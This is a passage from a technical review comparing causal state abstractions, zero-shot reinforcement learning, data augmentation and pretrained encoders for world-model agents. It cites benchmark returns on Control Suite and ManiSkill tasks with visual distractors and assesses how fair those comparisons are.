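Dropping a variable therefore means giving up the rewards that depend on it. A set of variables is sufficient for a new reward if it contains all the reward's causal ancestors. CDL's eight variables meet this condition for any reward defined on those eight. A designer who knows the tasks in advance can combine the smaller sets needed for each task. The drawer and lamp tasks together need five variables: the gripper, the drawer, the box, the lamp and the power.

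Kim also points out that a state can be sufficient for prediction without being sufficient for control. The present value of Pendharkar's patch, for example, doesn't help predict the next image but determines the best action. Kori and Russo apply a similar standard to identifiability. In their view, whether a difference between two learned models is acceptable depends on the intended use.

Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, build the smallest state description they can for one stated property. Their example is an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger on a grid without running out of battery. A 3-by-3 grid gives 93 states, and a 100-by-100 grid about ten million. If the property is that the battery never runs out, they can merge states that differ only in whether the passenger is aboard.

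The method first computes how likely each state is to satisfy the property. It then identifies causes, which are minimal combinations of facts that guarantee a given outcome, and groups the states that have the same causes. A fact can be a threshold, such as a battery level of at least 2. The method can therefore ignore differences between values of one variable, whereas CDL and CBM keep or drop whole variables.

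On several standard benchmarks, the resulting models were small and still gave nearly optimal policies. Causes found in a small model often carried over to larger versions of it with the same property, but a different property, such as delivering the passenger, would need a new analysis. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their method must currently analyse the whole original model first, which requires the heavy computation that an abstraction is supposed to avoid.

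### Reusing one description across rewards

Recent world models often share the dynamics between tasks and learn the rewards separately, as CBM does. *Dreamer 4*, the system in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), first learns to predict video from actions. It then receives a task description, which its policy and reward predictor use. The task cannot directly influence the predicted future, which prevents the model from treating the choice of task as a cause of what happens. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) also shares state prediction across all tasks and makes reward prediction specific to each.

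*CausalDreamer* follows this design and uses one set of four groups for all 20 test tasks. Its gains on altered tasks are weak evidence about new rewards, because those tasks kept the same kind of goal. Planning failed in the four new environments, but these had unfamiliar dynamics as well as unfamiliar rewards. The experiment therefore does not show whether the groups carry over to a new reward in a familiar environment.

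*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) improves the shared graph before the agent starts its task. The agent looks for actions whose effects are clearer under the causal model than under a fully connected one, and uses the new data to correct the graph. It then learns policies for later tasks with the corrected model. Cao, Feng and colleagues report better graphs and faster learning than other causal methods across six environments. During task learning, the agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the causal model predicts worse than the fully connected one, which offers some protection against arrows missing from the graph.

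The strongest result for reuse across rewards comes from a method that doesn't sort variables by cause. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that learn features $\varphi(s)$ from recordings without rewards, along with policies for many rewards of the form

$$R(s)=\varphi(s)^\top z,$$

where the vector $z$ specifies the task. Given a new task, the agent needs only a small number of states labelled with their rewards. It finds $z$ by linear regression and uses the matching policy without further training. In experiments that Touati and colleagues published in 2023, a related method reached about 80 per cent of the performance of leading algorithms trained fully on each Control Suite task.

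These agents are also limited to a family of rewards chosen in advance. If the features do not record the clock, no choice of $z$ can express a reward for opening the door at one o'clock. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the alternative of training on many randomly chosen rewards in the hope that they cover the later ones. The state description would then keep the clock only if some of those rewards depended on it.

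## Comparison with data augmentation and pretrained encoders

There are simpler ways to make an agent ignore its background than sorting state variables by cause. A designer can randomly alter the training images, reuse an encoder pretrained on a large image collection, or remove the decoder from the world model. Most published benchmarks measure only how well a method learns with a distractor in view. A method that does well on this may still fail when a new distractor appears after training, and one that handles both cases may still be misled by a distractor that is correlated with the task.

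### How the rivals work

Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of each image. CURL crops two random windows from each image and trains its encoder to recognise which windows came from the same image. DrQ-v2, as *VIGOR* (2026) describes it, shifts the images at random while an actor-critic algorithm learns from them. SVEA, a method from 2021, can also blend an unrelated picture $b$ into the observation:

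$$\tilde o=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,b.$$

SVEA trains its return estimate $Q$ on both $o$ and $\tilde o$ with the same target, $r+\gamma Q(o',a')$. The estimate can match that target for every $b$ only if it does not depend on $b$. SVEA leaves the next image $o'$ unblended because blending in a random picture would make the target fluctuate and training less stable.

Data augmentation teaches a policy to ignore only the kinds of variation that the designer chose. Random crops teach it to ignore shifts of the image, but CURL's encoder can still use the background video to match two crops of the same image, as DRIBO's encoder can to match its two views.

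Pretrained encoders bring in knowledge from other images. PIE-G keeps its encoder's weights fixed while the agent learns its task. R3M learns from first-person videos by contrasting frames from different times. A designer can also fine-tune the encoder on the new task, which adapts it to relevant details but may make it work less well in scenes unlike those used for training.

*GIRL* (2026) gives a reason why such features might resist distractors. It uses DINOv2, an encoder that learned from a large collection of natural images. Let $\Phi(o_t)$ be the encoder's summary of an image, and let $\bar o_t$ show the same scene with a different background. According to the paper,

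$$\|\Phi(o_t)-\Phi(\bar o_t)\|\ll\|\Phi(o_t)-\Phi(o_{t+k})\|$$

for moderate $k$, so a new background changes the features much less than a few steps of the robot's movement do. However, DINOv2 learned without actions or rewards, so it has no basis for separating the robot from another object in the foreground.

Other world models drop the image decoder. DreamerPro learns a set of reference vectors, called prototypes, and trains its latent state to predict which of them the current image resembles. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) reports that earlier decoder-free models did worse than Dreamer on Crafter, a survival game. It matches Dreamer there by predicting continuous, deterministic features. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) is also competitive with DreamerV3 without a decoder or augmentation, but the paper leaves tests with distracting backgrounds to future work.

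### The Denoised MDP benchmark

In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang and colleagues trained each method for a million steps on Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Reacher Easy. The table shows average returns over the three tasks, with five runs each. PI-SAC keeps only information that helps predict the future.

| Variant | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer | CURL | DBC | PI-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 801.4 ± 96.6 | 769.7 ± 97.1 | 848.6 ± 137.1 | 417.3 ± 183.2 | 297.4 ± 72.5 | 246.4 ± 56.6 |
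| Video background | 597.7 ± 117.8 | 407.1 ± 225.4 | 227.8 ± 102.7 | 478.0 ± 113.5 | 188.0 ± 67.4 | 131.7 ± 20.1 |
| Video and sensor noise | 563.1 ± 143.0 | 261.2 ± 200.4 | 212.4 ± 89.7 | 354.3 ± 119.9 | 79.9 ± 36.0 | 152.5 ± 12.6 |
| Video and camera jitter | 254.1 ± 114.2 | 151.7 ± 160.5 | 98.6 ± 27.7 | 390.4 ± 64.9 | 68.0 ± 38.4 | 91.6 ± 7.6 |

The Denoised MDP performed best with video backgrounds and with sensor noise. Dreamer did slightly better than the Denoised MDP without noise, and CURL did much better than it with a shaking camera.

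Wang and colleagues suggest that CURL benefits from random crops there because a crop imitates a camera movement. A network trained on every 64-pixel window of a 72-pixel image sees each scene under 81 shifts (nine horizontal by nine vertical), so a small camera movement produces nothing new. Wang and colleagues regard the crops as giving CURL extra information about the form of the noise. That caution is reasonable when comparing learning objectives, but someone building a robot often knows that its camera will shake.

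In these results, the three world models trained their policies by following the gradient of the predicted return back through the model. Wang and colleagues also trained policies with Soft Actor-Critic on the learned latent states. CURL uses Soft Actor-Critic too, so its scores are the same as before:

| Variant | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer | CURL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 587.1 | 480.2 | 575.4 | 417.3 |
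| Video background | 309.8 | 318.1 | 188.7 | 478.0 |
| Video and sensor noise | 288.2 | 197.3 | 218.2 | 354.3 |
| Video and camera jitter | 186.8 | 126.5 | 105.2 | 390.4 |

With this policy learner, CURL beat the Denoised MDP in all three noisy variants. On video backgrounds, the Denoised MDP's return fell by almost half, although it separated signal from noise in the same way. Its advantage in the first table therefore depends on how the policy learns as well as on what the latent state contains.

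### IFactor and DreamerPro on the same tasks

Liu and colleagues, who proposed IFactor, later reported returns on the same 12 combinations of task and noise, with three runs each:

| Task and variant | IFactor | DreamerPro | Denoised MDP | TIA | Dreamer | CURL | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, no noise | 874 | 803 | 771 | 766 | 714 | 171 | 182 |
| Cheetah, video | 573 | 366 | 431 | 388 | 171 | 70 | 248 |
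| Cheetah, sensor noise | 456 | 134 | 400 | 227 | 166 | 199 | 141 |
| Cheetah, camera jitter | 418 | 150 | 294 | 202 | 160 | 169 | 141 |
| Walker, no noise | 966 | 941 | 947 | 955 | 955 | 417 | 614 |
| Walker, video | 917 | 909 | 790 | 685 | 247 | 608 | 199 |
| Walker, sensor noise | 701 | 242 | 661 | 425 | 279 | 338 | 95 |
| Walker, camera jitter | 524 | 368 | 291 | 230 | 106 | 448 | 62 |
| Reacher, no noise | 924 | 924 | 686 | 587 | 876 | 663 | 95 |
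| Reacher, video | 963 | 555 | 544 | 123 | 253 | 751 | 102 |
| Reacher, sensor noise | 839 | 675 | 561 | 264 | 202 | 607 | 97 |
| Reacher, camera jitter | 736 | 675 | 213 | 89 | 109 | 632 | 87 |

IFactor had the highest return in every row except one, where it tied with DreamerPro. Its averages over the three tasks were 921 without noise, 818 with video backgrounds, 665 with sensor noise and 559 with camera jitter.

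Some of these leads are much more certain than others. On Reacher with a video background, IFactor scored 963 ± 10 and CURL, the next best, scored 751 ± 189. On Cheetah with a video background, IFactor scored 573 ± 193, little more than one standard error above the Denoised MDP's 431 ± 111. On Walker with the shaking camera, IFactor's lead of 76 over CURL is less than one standard error.

DreamerPro does not divide its latent state into groups. It still averaged 610 with video backgrounds, about the same as the Denoised MDP, and 398 with camera jitter, well above the Denoised MDP's average. A method can therefore match the Denoised MDP without sorting variables by cause. With sensor noise, however, DreamerPro averaged only 350.

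The results in the table also depend heavily on the task. DBC beat Dreamer on Cheetah with a video background but not on the other two tasks. CURL's good averages with video backgrounds come from Walker and Reacher, since it scored only 70 on Cheetah.

### How fair are these comparisons?

Wang and colleagues ran most methods without data augmentation, although they acknowledge that it strongly improves performance. They removed it from PI-SAC to test only its information objective, but kept it in CURL. This is reasonable for comparing objectives, but it does not show whether a Denoised MDP beats a well-augmented agent. The comparison did not include DrQ-v2, SVEA or an encoder pretrained on a large image collection.

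In a separate test, Wang and colleagues compared how well encoders predicted a robot's joint positions. The Denoised MDP's encoder did better than one trained by contrastive learning on a million images from RoboDesk. When the encoders could use three successive frames, the Denoised MDP's did better than those of DBC and CURL but worse than PI-SAC's.

The methods also had different inputs and action rates. DBC received three stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, while the world models received single frames of 64 by 64 and carried information forward in their latent states. CURL and PI-SAC held each action for four simulator steps on Cheetah and Reacher, and the other learned methods held it for two. Wang and colleagues did match the sizes of the three world models, at about 7.5 million parameters each.

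Liu and colleagues copied every baseline score except DreamerPro's from Wang and colleagues' work. They matched many settings, but IFactor's latent state had 420 numbers, compared with 280 for the Denoised MDP. IFactor's policy received 280 of its 420 numbers, twice as many as the Denoised MDP's policy. Some of IFactor's advantage may therefore come from the larger latent state rather than from the four groups.

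In the noisy variants, the averages of the copied task scores differ from the published means. The largest difference is for TIA with sensor noise, where the task scores average 305 and the published mean is 261. These differences do not change the ranking of the methods.

The ± values in Wang and colleagues' averages are close to the mean of the three tasks' standard deviations, so they overstate the uncertainty of the averages themselves. If all runs are independent, the individual results put the Denoised MDP's lead over CURL with video backgrounds at about 2.7 standard errors, CURL's lead with camera jitter at about four, and Dreamer's lead without noise at less than one. These figures account for variation between runs, but three tasks are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on others.

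IFactor's results also need confirmation by other researchers. *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* reported new runs in which IFactor had no consistent advantage.

### HRSSM and images of real homes

Sun and colleagues provide a later comparison with HRSSM, their model that combines bisimulation with hidden blocks of video. One branch encodes the incomplete video and is updated directly by training. The other encodes the complete video, and its weights are a slow moving average of the first branch's weights. Both branches share a summary of the past, which keeps their latent states from diverging.

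Sun and colleagues prove that hiding exogenous variables does no harm if those variables affect neither the reward nor the endogenous state and evolve independently of the variables that remain. But random blocks can also hide the robot, so HRSSM relies on the bisimulation loss to retain information about reward and movement. On six Control Suite tasks with video backgrounds, HRSSM outperformed most other methods. It fell slightly behind RePo and DeepMDP on Cartpole Swingup, perhaps because the blocks sometimes hid the thin pole.

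They also tested two robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill with realistic images of homes in the background. The returns after 100,000 training steps were:

| Task | TIA | Denoised MDP | RePo | HRSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube | 274 ± 173 | 155 ± 71 | 83 ± 22 | 284 ± 85 |
| Turn Faucet | 47 ± 23 | 71 ± 27 | 92 ± 88 | 278 ± 97 |

HRSSM clearly led on the faucet task but was level with TIA on the cube task. DreamerV3 scored 138 ± 83 on the faucet task, above TIA and the Denoised MDP, the two models that separate signal from noise. HRSSM builds on DreamerV3, while TIA and the Denoised MDP originally extended the first Dreamer, so the newer base may account for part of HRSSM's lead. HRSSM and RePo had six random seeds, and TIA and the Denoised MDP had three.

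When agents learn with distractors in view, IFactor therefore has the best results on the three Control Suite tasks, and HRSSM has the best results on the two ManiSkill tasks. Sun and colleagues did not compare HRSSM with IFactor, CURL, DrQ-v2, SVEA or a pretrained encoder.

### New distractors after training

Wang and colleagues describe no separate set of videos for testing, so a high return with a video background does not show that their agent can cope with a different video. The earlier tests of TIA showed that an agent trained with one kind of background can lose half its return with another. Iso-Dreamer also did worse than Dave and Rueckert's own method on unfamiliar videos.

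*Dream to Generalize* (2025) trained every agent on plain backgrounds and tested it on complex ones, using six Control Suite tasks and robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. The baselines included CURL, Dreamer, DreamerPro and three methods designed for new scenes. SODA trains its encoder to give similar features for augmented and unaugmented images. SECANT trains an expert policy, then trains a second policy to imitate it on augmented images. PAD keeps adjusting its encoder during the test by predicting actions. The paper claims an improvement of 117 per cent over earlier methods on the Control Suite, but it did not compare against TIA, the Denoised MDP or IFactor.

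*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) compares augmentation with pretrained encoders more directly. Its agents trained in one house and then faced three levels of changed appearance. After 300,000 training steps, PPO succeeded in 52 per cent of trials at the first level, both with and without augmentation. At the second level, it succeeded in 35 per cent with augmentation and 29 per cent without, but the confidence interval for the difference between the two performance drops included zero.

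Frozen DINOv2 features helped much more. PPO with these features succeeded in 72, 65 and 66 per cent of trials at the three levels. TD-MPC2, which plans in a latent state learned without a decoder, reached 88, 82 and 80 per cent with the same features, and did better than with its own learned encoder. This doesn't show that planning caused TD-MPC2's advantage over PPO, because the two agents also differed in learning algorithm and number of trainable parameters. At the first level, PPO did worse with two other pretrained encoders than without pretraining, reaching at most 47 per cent with I-JEPA and 35 per cent with MAE.

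*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that pretrained encoders did not reduce the data needed or improve performance in unfamiliar conditions, compared with encoders learned from scratch. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims the opposite in its title.

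Such disagreements may arise because a world model has more places to fail. *VIGOR* argues that a robust encoder is not enough, because the dynamics model must also predict consistently when the scene changes. If a new background shifts the encoding slightly and each predicted step enlarges the shift by 10 per cent, the shift is more than four times as large after 15 steps. Leaving out the decoder does not prevent this. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) points out that the encoder in TD-MPC2, which has no decoder, still receives the corrupted pixels.

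The kind of distractor matters too. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) tested DINO-WM, a world model built on pretrained features, in a real scene with a robot. The model's predictions were accurate in familiar scenes but much less so when a box, a kettle and a pressure pot appeared. This is consistent with *GIRL*'s explanation, because a kettle on the table is a new foreground object rather than a new background. Predictions improved when a vision-language model identified the unfamiliar objects and the researchers modified the input images accordingly.

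Additional training can make pretrained features more robust. *JEPA-Bisim* adds bisimulation to them and introduces most of its visual changes only at test time. It reports that, with 1,000 training samples on the block-pushing task PushT, moving distractors reduced its model's performance by 17 per cent and the other model's by 75 per cent. *World-Gymnast* (2026) instead used an image generator to add random objects to a robot's training images. The resulting policy was the most robust of three on images with distractors that it had not trained on, and also did better on the original tasks.

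The evidence for models that sort variables by cause is weaker. *CausalDreamer* beat the pretrained model it started from on two tasks with new backgrounds, but the comparison did not control for its extra training. *CF-JEPA* was tested on the same kind of distractors it was trained on. None of these experiments compares such a model with both strong augmentation and an independently pretrained encoder on distractors new to all the agents. TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 features therefore has the strongest measured result for new scenes, but it is not known whether a model with separate groups of variables would beat it.

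*Segment to Focus* shows how to design a fairer test. It recorded each trajectory twice, with and without distractors, so the robot behaved identically in both versions. The policies that produced the recordings used the simulator's state, not images, so the backgrounds could not influence their actions. The training and test videos came from separate collections. With these controls, a difference in performance must come from how a method handles the distractors.

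### Distractors that are correlated with the task

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the sensor-noise variant comes closest to having a distractor linked to the task, because the brightness of a background patch changes the reward. IFactor did best there, with an average of 665, followed by the Denoised MDP. But the link between brightness and reward is real and does not change after training, so the variant doesn't test whether an agent relies on a correlation that later stops holding.

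In the earlier corridor example, the best policy in training follows the background colour instead of the sign, and it fails when the colour stops matching the goal. If the designer swaps blue and orange at random during training, the colour matches the goal only half the time. The best policy is then to follow the sign, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time in both environments.

This augmentation works without a second training environment, but only because the designer already knows that the colour is misleading. Choosing an augmentation in effect means supplying a causal assumption by hand. In the traffic-light example, swapping red and green would remove information that the driver needs.

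Even with a frozen encoder that represents both the sign and the colour, the policy can still learn to follow the colour. IFactor's test for reward relevance also keeps the colour. MISA, which compares training environments, lost less return than Soft Actor-Critic and IRM when a spurious copy of a cartpole variable changed scale. That experiment used a list of numbers instead of images and did not include IFactor or a pretrained encoder, so no method has been shown to work best on visual distractors whose link to the task breaks after training.
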